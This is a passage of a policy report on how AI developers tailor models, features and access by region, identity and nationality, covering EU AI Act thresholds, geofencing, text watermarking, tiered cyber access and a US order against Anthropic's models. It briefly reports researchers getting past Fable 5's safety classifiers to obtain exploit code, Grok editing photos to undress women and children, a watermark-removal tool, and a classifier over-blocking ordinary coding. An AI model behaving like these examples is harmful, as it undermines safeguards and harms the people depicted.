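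Most regional training would be milder than training on sabotaged code, so a November 2025 test by the security company CrowdStrike is more relevant. Its researchers asked the downloadable R1 to write programs, and 19% of the results had serious security flaws. When they mentioned that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike suspects that training R1 to follow Chinese political rules unintentionally caused this effect. This is plausible but unproven, because nobody outside DeepSeek can compare R1 with a version that never had such training.

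The change can also be narrower than the developer wants. Perplexity found that its retrained R1 reasoned about as well as the original, which suggests that retraining did little harm to its other abilities. But a developer who posts as xlr8harder soon reported that the model still refused many political requests in Chinese, a problem that testing only in English would have missed.

Faults are often easy to repair once someone has found them. OpenAI researchers reported in June 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model that narrow training had damaged. The main expense is checking every variant, language and release for faults, which gives developers a reason to make few variants even when each one costs almost nothing to train.

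### When EU law treats a variant as a new model

A company that changes somebody else's model may become a provider under the AI Act, with a provider's duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with as much computing as Grok 4, that is about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than Anthropic used to train most Claude models released in 2026. The threshold for R1 would have been tens of thousands of times the computing Perplexity used to change it.

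The modifier often can't know how much computing the original model took, because developers tend not to disclose it. The guidelines then use a third of the Act's own threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would cost between $4 million and $19 million at the computing prices Denain and Wu assume. A large company could reach that threshold with an ambitious national version, but probably wouldn't with an adapter for dialect. Even if it did reach the threshold, its duties to document the model and its training data would cover only the modification.

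Under the guidelines, any changes a developer makes to its own model after the main training run are part of the same model's lifecycle. So OpenAI could not avoid the copyright and documentation duties for an underlying GPT model by giving Europeans a specially tuned version.

A different test, which doesn't depend on computing power, applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Slaughter and May explain that a business using an AI system takes on the provider's role if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts its own name on one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. A recruitment firm could take on that role just by giving a system new instructions. Slaughter and May doubt that such a firm could perform all the provider's duties, many of which require knowledge of a system it didn't build.

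### Mostly content, seldom safety

So far, developers have made regional variants mainly to meet governments' demands about content or customers' needs in language and custom. None of the variants described here lets a developer escape a safety rule, such as those in the AI Act or SB 53, by offering a more dangerous model elsewhere. This is partly because those rules mostly require testing, documentation and security, which a developer can't avoid by retuning the model's answers for one region.

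Developers also have their own reasons to refuse help with weapons in every country, so the burden *B* of applying such a refusal worldwide is small. When they loosen safeguards, they have tended to do so based on who the customer is rather than where the customer lives. Anthropic did this with Claude Gov, and with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards.

Outsiders might not notice a weaker regional version. *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out that, for a closed model, nobody outside the company can easily tell what is in the weights and what is in a filter. A developer could make such a version with some further post-training and testing. This already works well for political censorship, where the same base model can be trained to repeat a government's position in one version and contradict it in another.

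## Features and releases withheld by location

A company can also obey a strict rule by geofencing, which means withholding a feature, an app or its whole service where the rule applies. It only needs a good enough way to tell where users are, since it doesn't have to retrain or otherwise change the model.

### Working out where a user is

To determine a user's country, most services first check the network address that the user's device sends with each request. Internet providers hold these addresses in blocks, and some firms sell databases that match each block to a country. These firms generally claim to get the country right more than 99% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, a service with 500 million users would place 5 million of them in the wrong country.

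A virtual private network (VPN) defeats this check by sending a user's traffic through a server elsewhere. The AI company sees that server's address, so a person in Hamburg can appear to be in Chicago. Companies can buy lists of VPN addresses and block those too, as film-streaming services do. But the lists go out of date quickly, and blocking the addresses shuts out customers who use a VPN for ordinary security reasons.

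Other evidence of location is harder to fake. A phone number's prefix shows a country, and the first digits of a payment card identify the bank that issued it. App stores assign each customer to a country and offer only the apps available there. In January 2025, DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy, although people who had already installed it could keep using it. Companies also combine signals. When Apple withheld its first AI features from iPhones in the EU in 2024, the block applied only to people who were in the EU and had an Apple account registered there, so an American visiting Rome could still use the features.

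Under European tax law, the tax on a digital subscription depends on the customer's country, so larger sellers must keep two pieces of evidence of where the customer is, such as a billing address and an IP address. A company with paying subscribers in Europe has therefore covered much of its identification cost, *I*, before any AI rule applies. Companies have less evidence of where their free users are.

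### How accurate a geofence must be

Courts accepted imperfect geofences long before modern chatbots existed. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. Experts had told the court that network addresses would identify about 70% of French users, and that asking people to declare their country could raise this to about 90%, which the court considered good enough. Some weeks later Yahoo banned such auctions for everybody, though it denied that the ruling was the reason.

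The EU's highest court ruled similarly in 2019 that Google did not have to remove links from its search results worldwide when a European exercised the right to be forgotten. But Google did have to take measures that would "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching the links through its foreign sites. A company could probably meet that standard even if some determined users got around the block with a VPN.

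The AI Act sets no figure for how accurately a provider must block users by location. It also covers output used in the EU, which raises a problem that Yahoo did not have, since blocking European users doesn't stop an app's output from reaching Europe. Slaughter and May point out that a single piece of AI-generated content, made in the United States and shared on social media in Europe, could bring its provider within the Act.

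The European Commission's guidelines on transparency advise that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use in the EU should not be enough on its own to trigger the duties. Yet other Commission guidance suggests that a provider can't rely on its terms of use alone, and the law firm Slaughter and May finds it unclear what else a provider would have to show. The firm expects some companies to respond with stricter terms and technical limits on where output can go, and others to withhold features or whole products from European customers.

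### How often Europe has waited

The best evidence on how often developers hold models back comes from GovAI. Its researchers collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compared their availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the results on 29 June.

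Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). These counts suggest that the study's total of 68 cases includes a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product, which leaves three unassigned.

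Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text-only models. The EU had a higher rate than the UK even though their data protection laws were broadly the same throughout, since Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU. The researchers attribute the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance from its regulators on how the law applied to language models. If they are right, developers were often reacting as much to uncertainty about the law as to its requirements.

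CEPA reported that many European policymakers suspected American companies of slowing their launches on purpose to undermine new rules. The study can't rule this out, because its attributions rest largely on what companies and regulators disclosed. However, the timing gives the companies some support, because delays became rarer as regulators clarified the law. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four developers delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK, although several restricted models went only to selected organisations under trusted-access programmes. GovAI's second explanation for the decline is that the developers had turned from research groups into commercial companies with lawyers and a stronger interest in selling everywhere.

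That may also help explain why Meta had the highest rate, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and about 15% in the UK. Meta gave away the weights of most of its language models during this period. OpenAI and Anthropic lose subscriptions each week they stay out of a market, whereas Meta lost little immediate income by keeping a free model from Europeans. In the cost comparison, *P* was small, so even a modest legal risk could outweigh it.

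The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. In the four months since then, no company appears to have withheld a leading model from the EU because of the Act, though that is a short time and companies do not always give their reasons.

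Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to consider such delays when they design AI rules. A proposal before the European Parliament would make data protection rules easier for AI developers to work with, while a review of copyright law, including the AI Act's copyright provisions, could make releases harder.

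### A divided product around a single model

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Businesses in the EU and the United States could build the model into their own software from the same day, but Anthropic's own web app did not reach the EU until 71 days later. The model ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. This was the only time in the study that either market had to wait for the top-ranked model.

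Anthropic released a better model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 108 days after Claude 3 Opus. Europeans who depended on the web app therefore had no access to Opus for about two thirds of the time it was the company's best model. During that time, someone in Lyon could still use the same weights through another company's app.

The difference is probably due to who is responsible for personal data. Anthropic offered the web app directly to the public and decided how to handle users' conversations, so it carried most of the duties under the GDPR. A business that built its own service on the model would normally carry those duties for its customers. Any obstacle Anthropic saw in Europe therefore came from serving consumers directly, and it could address that without changing the model.

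Google also divided its products by location. In 2023 it postponed the EU release of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns. Its AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results, appeared in the United States in May 2024 and then spread to more than 100 countries, while Europeans still got the traditional list of links. CEPA found this difference by running the same search in Brussels and Washington.

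### What a count of absences misses

A study of release dates can't detect a model that was released on time but in a different form. In April 2024 OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a memory feature that carried details between conversations, but left out Europe and South Korea. The models were available in both places, but the assistant was less useful without memory. The study also treats flagship models and minor updates alike, and it leaves out developers such as Apple and xAI.

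The 89% of releases that reached the EU on time are even harder to interpret. A developer might have followed a European rule in its single training run, which would extend the rule's benefits to users everywhere, or it might have added a filter for Europeans alone. It may also have already been doing what the rule required, or have ignored the rule. All four cases would look the same in the data, and only the first is a Brussels effect. The low rate of delay therefore shows that European rules have seldom kept frontier models out, but it provides very little evidence about whether those rules have spread.

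### Italy's block and its uneven legacy

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. EU law generally forbids companies from shutting out customers from one member state, but makes an exception where a legal requirement leaves them no choice.

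People in Italy began getting around the block at once. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose over the same period, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The early fall in output suggests that the block worked, but only until people got around it.

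OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, and the changes it made that month applied to different groups of people. New users in Italy had to confirm their age. People across the EU got a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Users everywhere could turn off their chat history, which also kept those conversations out of training. The Italian order may or may not have prompted this last change.

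The Italian authority had objected to how OpenAI trained its models, but OpenAI got back into Italy by changing its notices, forms and settings, none of which required a new model. If regulators accept changes to the serving layer as a remedy for a complaint about training, the company can decide which countries get those changes.

### A block where the law requires it

The social network X announced a worldwide limit on Grok's image tools together with one that depended on location. Around the start of 2026, X users were asking Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for users in any country. It also said it would geoblock the generation of such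 images of real people where they were illegal.

X could have used the same location check for both functions, so cost doesn't explain why it treated them differently. The public was angriest about users altering photographs that women had posted of themselves, so a worldwide ban on editing helped X's reputation most. X restricted the other function only as far as local law required.

To apply a block only "where illegal", a company has to know each country's law as well as the user's location. Laws on sexualised images differ in whether they cover adults, swimwear or pictures that nobody shares. They also change. During the negotiations over the AI Omnibus, EU legislators added nudification apps to the practices that the AI Act bans outright, according to Slaughter and May. A company that follows each local rule has to track these differences and changes, most of which it could ignore if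 it applied one restriction worldwide.

### Meta's exclusion by licence

Geofencing works only if the company controls the service. A developer that publishes its weights can't see who runs them, so it has to rely on a contract.

Meta excluded the EU from part of its Llama 3.2 release in September 2024. The licence for the larger models, which could read images as well as text, gave no rights to individuals who lived in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. People in the EU could use the small, text-only models like anyone else. CEPA reports that Meta had earlier blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" for its decision to keep a multimodal model out of Europe. Meta repeated the exclusion in April 2025 for Llama 4, all of whose models could read images.

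Meta's terms for Llama 3.2's image models depend on where a person or company is based, so using a VPN doesn't change whether the exclusion applies. The terms make an exception for people who use a finished product. A company in Texas could build an app on the models and offer it in Paris, but a company in Paris could not build the same app. The exclusion reduced Meta's dealings with Europe but still let Europeans use products built on the models, and European developers lost the most.

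A contract of this kind restrains companies with legal departments much better than it restrains individuals. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run it anywhere, and Meta would struggle to find out. The contract is therefore an easy way for Meta to limit its legal risk, but it gives the company little control over who has the technology.

### Why a feature is easier to withhold than a product

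Apple has withheld AI features from Europe more than once. In 2024 it kept Apple Intelligence off iPhones in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, arguing that having to let rival products work with its own could put users' privacy and security at risk. Mac users in the EU got the features first, and Apple planned to bring them to European iPhones and iPads in April 2025. In June 2026 it decided to withhold Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, from iPhones in the EU.

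The difference between devices suggests that the obstacle in 2024 was competition rules rather than AI rules. Apple withheld the features on the iPhone and iPad, whose operating systems the Commission had designated under the Digital Markets Act, but not on the Mac, whose operating system it had not. The rules on AI were the same for all three devices, and so were most of the features.

Apple responded differently to the same law on app stores, building a European version that allows rivals. It could hardly have sold iPhones in Europe with no way to install apps, but it can still sell them without the latest assistant. Withholding a feature is therefore far cheaper than leaving a market. In the earlier example, the developer gave up 300 million in profit if it withdrew. If a company would instead lose only 10 million by leaving out a feature, because Europeans would buy nearly as many phones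 without it, any rule that cost more than 10 million to satisfy would keep the feature out of Europe.

Companies can therefore withhold much of what they make from the EU even if, as Bradford observes, they rarely give up the EU market. The more AI reaches people as one feature of a phone, a search engine or an office program, the less reliably a strict market's size will get companies to release that feature there under its rules.

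Such features have usually reached Europeans after a delay. CEPA noted that most companies eventually adapted to the EU's rules because the market was too lucrative to ignore. It also noted that OpenAI released its Advanced Voice Mode there after doubts about whether the AI Act's limits on emotion recognition would apply to it. Věra Jourová, then an EU commissioner, said a product might come "one, two months, half a year later" and considered that delay acceptable in exchange for safer technology.

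### The duty to mark AI-generated text

Two leading developers have responded in opposite ways to a rule about marking AI output, so the rule is a good test of whether companies will treat locations differently because of the AI Act.

Article 50 of the Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus gave existing ones until 2 December (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Around 190 organisations have signed a code of practice on marking. For most formats, the code calls for both a digitally signed label in the file and an invisible watermark. Plain text has no file to hold a label, so developers have to put the mark in the words.

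Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model writes by picking each word, partly at random, from a list of likely ones. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, either "grey" or "overcast" would do. The watermark replaces the usual random number with one calculated from a secret key and the previous few words. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit the pattern it produces. A single choice isn't enough to prove anything, but several hundred can show that the model was very likely involved. The watermark is weak in passages that allow little choice of words, such as facts, sums and most computer code.

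The watermark affects only how the software picks from the list of possible next words, which the model's weights produce as usual. A developer should therefore be able to use the same copy of the model for every request and choose which responses to watermark.

Anthropic, however, marks Claude's text as AI-generated worldwide because, as it said in August, "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region." *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic began with new models and has been adding older ones. The marks also appear when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

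On 5 October, OpenAI decided to watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only for users in the EU. Businesses that build on its models can turn the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI is "not making text watermarking a global default at launch" and wants room to learn from experience.

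### Why the two companies differ

Slaughter and May's suggestion that Anthropic was saving computing power looks doubtful. This kind of watermark doesn't need a second model, and Anthropic describes the effect on speed as negligible. OpenAI's opt-in shows that a developer can turn on such a watermark for only some customers.

However, "durable" more likely refers to the difficulty of keeping text in one region. When a business builds on Claude, Anthropic may not know where the readers are, and even a user correctly identified as American can post Claude's text on a German website. If Anthropic marks all of the text, it doesn't have to predict where it will end up.

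OpenAI has left much of that problem to its customers. Article 50 applies to providers of finished AI systems and not directly to providers of the underlying models, so a firm that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model may be the one that has to comply. Wilson Sonsini notes that such a firm can use the model developer's watermark but stays responsible for the result. With an opt-in, the firm decides whether it has European users and bears the consequences of a mistake.

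The burden *B* of a worldwide watermark comes mostly from customers' reactions. The watermark adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer, but Slaughter and May report that Anthropic's announcement caused an angry reaction online. Users worried that the mark would alter the text, or that software would label their own writing as AI-generated after Claude had corrected it. According to CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, the developer Guillaume Meyer soon released a tool intended to remove the mark. OpenAI had good reason not to impose a watermark on Americans whose law did not require one.

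OpenAI's treatment of images supports that explanation. The company adds signed labels and invisible watermarks to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its service for developers, and not only for European users. It began using SynthID for these images in May 2026, before the duty applied. People expect to be warned about fake photographs, and marking images has caused little protest. The same article of the law covers images and text, and OpenAI could separate European users as easily for one as for the other. Since it still has a worldwide practice for images and a regional one for text, divisibility can't explain the difference.

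California may also have had some influence. CREATe says that a similar Californian law took effect on the same day as Article 50. That law covers images, video and audio but not text, so it gives developers another reason to mark images widely but can't explain the watermark in Claude's text.

Neither company has committed permanently to its current approach. Anthropic is still looking at alternatives and describes its worldwide marking as the arrangement "at launch". OpenAI used the same phrase for its regional watermark, and Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that the company has not said whether the watermark will become a worldwide default. If Anthropic finds a reliable way to separate European text, users elsewhere could lose the mark as easily as Airbnb's customers lost their right to full deletion.

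### What people outside Europe gain

A worldwide watermark is useful only if it survives editing and someone can detect it. In OpenAI's test of its own watermark, with a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones, but only 17% after someone had changed a quarter of the words. Heavy editing also weakens Anthropic's watermark. On some older Claude models, the watermark may be missing if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words, which developers can do as easily in Europe as in the United States.

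Tools for detecting marks are less widely available than the marks themselves. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use its detector. Anthropic offers a free public tool for files, but restricts its text detector to organisations that qualify under the EU code and some businesses that need it to comply with the Act. Its examples of qualifying organisations include regulators, the media, fact-checkers and "EU civil society groups". A campaign group in Berlin falls into the last category, but one in São Paulo has to wait for Anthropic to widen access, even though its members read just as much watermarked text.

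## Access by tier and by nationality

Developers also use tiered access, giving users different capabilities or safeguards according to who they are or what work they do. For example, a bank's security team may get help that the same company refuses to an anonymous user in the same country. Developers introduced tiers mainly to control dangerous abilities, not to satisfy one country's law, but the tiers show how much products from a single training run can differ.

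### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same underlying model and the same price. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

The two differ in their safety classifiers. Fable 5's classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training a rival on its answers. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers these requests instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic found that more than 95% of sessions never triggered this switch. In its tests on hacking tasks, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, while the company described Mythos 5 as better at cybersecurity than any other model in the world. The testers did not try to evade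 the classifiers, so the result is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would hold up against a determined attacker.

In *Same model, different safeguards*, Nachez describes these safeguards as a layer that Anthropic applies when the model runs, separate from the weights. The strict version therefore costs more to build. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is the same system with some of the filters off. A developer that has already built a strict version this way can offer a laxer one at almost no extra cost.

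Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the November 2026 versions, are again one model. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. People who use Fable for work that doesn't trigger those safeguards lose very little performance.

A developer can also switch filters on and off by subject. Anthropic planned to give some biologists the model without its biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters still on. Security professionals who get relaxed cyber filters are still subject to the biology filters. With four levels of cyber restriction and two of biology, one training run could in principle yield eight products.

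### Admission by identity and purpose

In April 2026, Anthropic selected about 50 organisations to use an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to find flaws in critical software under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 6 October, it merged Glasswing with an older programme for security professionals and invited applications for three tiers of access (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

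Anthropic already had a way for customers to benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Claude Security, a product for businesses, scans a customer's code with Mythos and returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is much lower when users receive only these results, because they cannot steer the model towards an attack.

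| Access | Who can have it | Cybersecurity work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Public models | General public | Everyday secure coding |
| Claude Security | Enterprise customers | Scan results and patches, with no direct use of Mythos |
| Defense tier | Approved organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis |
| Red Team tier | Approved organisations, up to 75 people each | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits |
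| Specialized tier | Approved organisations, up to 25 people each | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

An individual who applies for the Defense tier shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives a target of two days for these decisions. Applicants for the Red Team tier must also show evidence of professional testing work, and the target for that tier is two weeks. The Specialized tier has no target, because Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government.

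The model already exists, so the company's main work in offering a tier is identifying users and deciding whom to trust with it. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and whom Anthropic approved in the afternoon, when all that had changed was what the company knew about the researcher.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. According to the same newsletter, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) had already announced less restricted access to GPT-5 for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. The name GPT-5.4-Cyber doesn't show whether OpenAI trained the model further or only removed filters, but neither would require a second main training run. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes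 selective access as a new source of power for both companies, since a security firm's success now depends partly on which models it can use.

These programmes weaken the argument that training one model for the whole world spreads the strictest jurisdiction's rules, at least for rules about what a model may do for its users. If one country banned AI help with test attacks, Anthropic could close the Red Team tier to organisations registered there and leave it open to everyone else. A government that wanted fewer restrictions for its own security teams would not need a national model to get them.

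### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. In *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that it was apparently the first American export control on particular AI models rather than on the chips that run them.

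The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in making the breach look minor. Its broader objection, which doesn't depend on those tests, was that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such tricks, so a government that recalled models over narrow breaches would stop nearly every new release.

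Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everybody. The order took effect immediately, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July with a new safety classifier.

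### Why Americans lost access too

The order was about one group of people, but the shutdown affected everybody. Most customers around the world lost access to Fable 5 because the order covered them, not because a frontier model is indivisible. Customers in Brazil or Germany, for example, would have lost it even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users perfectly.

The order left Americans free to use both models, so indivisibility explains only why they lost access. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality because it didn't know which of them were foreign. The model itself was easy to divide, since Anthropic could turn the same weights on for one account and off for another, and already did so with Mythos 5.

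Blocking users by location would not have solved this, because more than 20 million people who live in the United States are not citizens, and millions of Americans live abroad. American export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". The authorities can impose civil penalties for unintentional violations, so Anthropic could not count on the tolerance courts have shown towards imperfect geofences.

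Much of the use of Fable 5 was also indirect. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a company's internal tools or automated agents might send requests to the models on behalf of foreign staff. Anthropic might know that its customer was a software firm in Ohio but not that the request came from an Indian engineer on a work visa.

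In the earlier formula, the costs of duplication and verification were close to zero here, but the identification cost *I* was prohibitive. The order also left no compliant version that Anthropic could offer to everyone, so it could treat all users alike only by serving none of them. The burden *B* was therefore all of its American business in Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

*I* was so high partly because Anthropic had no time, but it also depended on which group the government had chosen. On 26 June the government approved organisations instead of excluding individuals by nationality, and Anthropic could carry that out with a list of names. The same was true of an older model, Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of the roughly 200 organisations with that model still had it a week into the shutdown. The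 two that confirmed this, Dragos and Cisco, are American, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. Anthropic had chosen these organisations itself, so it knew who they were and could deal with them individually. It did not know this about the hundreds of millions of people to whom it had released Fable 5.

### One new classifier for everyone

The classifier that came with Fable 5's return is a separate case. Anthropic trained it while working with the US government, and it blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The dispute between Anthropic and the US government therefore made the tool more restrictive for programmers in other countries too, such as one in Nairobi.

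The classifier is separate from the model's weights, so Anthropic could have run the new one for some accounts and the old one for others, or varied it by country. It had little reason to, because an attacker could use a VPN to reach whichever country had the weaker filter, and an exploit written in one country works on computers in all of them. Offering a laxer version only to Americans would have required the nationality check that Anthropic lacked. By comparison, *B* was mostly the annoyance of programmers, some of whom might switch to a rival.

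One government's concern changed what a frontier model does for users everywhere. But the government's influence came from its power over a company in its own country, which is a different mechanism from the California effect. There was also no published rule for other governments to copy or other developers to follow.

Anthropic has since applied the classifier less uniformly. The tiers that opened in October relax the cyber safeguards for approved professionals, and their published conditions don't require a particular nationality. Anthropic now applies the strict default worldwide and makes exceptions based on a person's work.

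### Foreign organisations and the restricted models

Anthropic had begun admitting foreign organisations to Mythos shortly before the order. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries on 2 June, but did not name them. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, citing the Financial Times, lists Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand; seven EU members, including France and Germany; and Switzerland, India, Japan and South Korea. Bellan's *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15+ countries* (2026), also citing the Financial Times, reports that ENISA, NATO and Samsung were among the bodies given access.

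Ten days later the order barred foreigners from using Mythos 5. When American organisations regained access on 26 June, Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners with the government.

ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September. An EU spokesman confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing it and that OpenAI had provided its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, and by the time ENISA got it, there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, that the agency could not use (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*, 2026). Only some vetted American organisations had Mythos 5.1 until the October programme opened, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

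An EU agency waited all summer for access to a model that no European rule barred. Anthropic consults the US government about who may use Mythos, so American security policy probably explains more of the delay than anything the EU did. OpenAI's earlier grant of access shows that not every restricted model required such a wait, though US authorities had issued a public order against Mythos 5 but not against OpenAI's models.

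Foreign organisations can now apply on the same published terms as American ones. For the top tier, they still depend on the opinion of the US government, which takes part in reviewing every application. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

### Whether Anthropic could cut off only foreigners next time

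Anthropic has introduced identity checks for some users, which might let it obey a similar order without shutting out Americans. The checks were probably not meant to bring Fable 5 back, although Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggested in June that they might be. Anthropic had already announced its work with Persona, an identity-checking company, in April, and had updated its privacy policy four days before the order. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* reports that Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, also wrote that the change affected few users and had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos.

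An identity document does not necessarily show nationality. Gizmodo points out that driving licences in most American states do not show citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can get them. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic accepts driving licences, passports and national identity cards from most countries. It could require an American passport, but that would exclude the many Americans who have none. It would also exclude some people with only a foreign passport who would be entitled to access, because American export rules usually treat permanent residents like citizens.

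The prospects for restricting access by nationality differ between the restricted models and the public ones. Anthropic could probably cut off foreign organisations from Mythos within hours, because it already holds each organisation's name, address and registration number. Foreign employees of American organisations would be harder to exclude, but their employers could identify many of them, because they must record whether a new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. Anthropic already makes organisations vouch for their security controls, and could make them vouch for their users' nationality too. That would shift much of the burden of identification to the customer, as OpenAI did with its optional watermark for businesses.

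Some infrastructure already includes part of a nationality check. On 30 November, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector through AWS GovCloud (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). GovCloud is a separate part of Amazon's cloud, run by American citizens, and Amazon requires the person responsible for each account to be an American citizen or permanent resident. In a future shutdown, Anthropic could plausibly keep such a service running.

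A clean separation still looks infeasible for Fable, because Anthropic checks few of its users and many of the rest reach the model through other companies' software. The most Anthropic could do quickly is cut off everyone's access and restore it as people prove their status. It expects a check to take under five minutes, so an American with a passport might regain access the same day. People without suitable documents would wait longer, as would businesses that had to sort their own staff first.

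Customers might also refuse identity checks. Discord, a messaging service, dropped its own plan to use Persona after researchers found that Persona had compared people's biometric data with government watchlists. If many of Anthropic's American customers refused, a selective cut-off could lose Anthropic a good part of the business it was trying to save.

Better checks would make a future order easier to issue and to obey. The government's action in June deprived American businesses of a product they had paid for, so they had a reason to want the action reversed quickly. An order that affected only foreigners would meet less resistance at home and might last longer.

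### China's draft export controls

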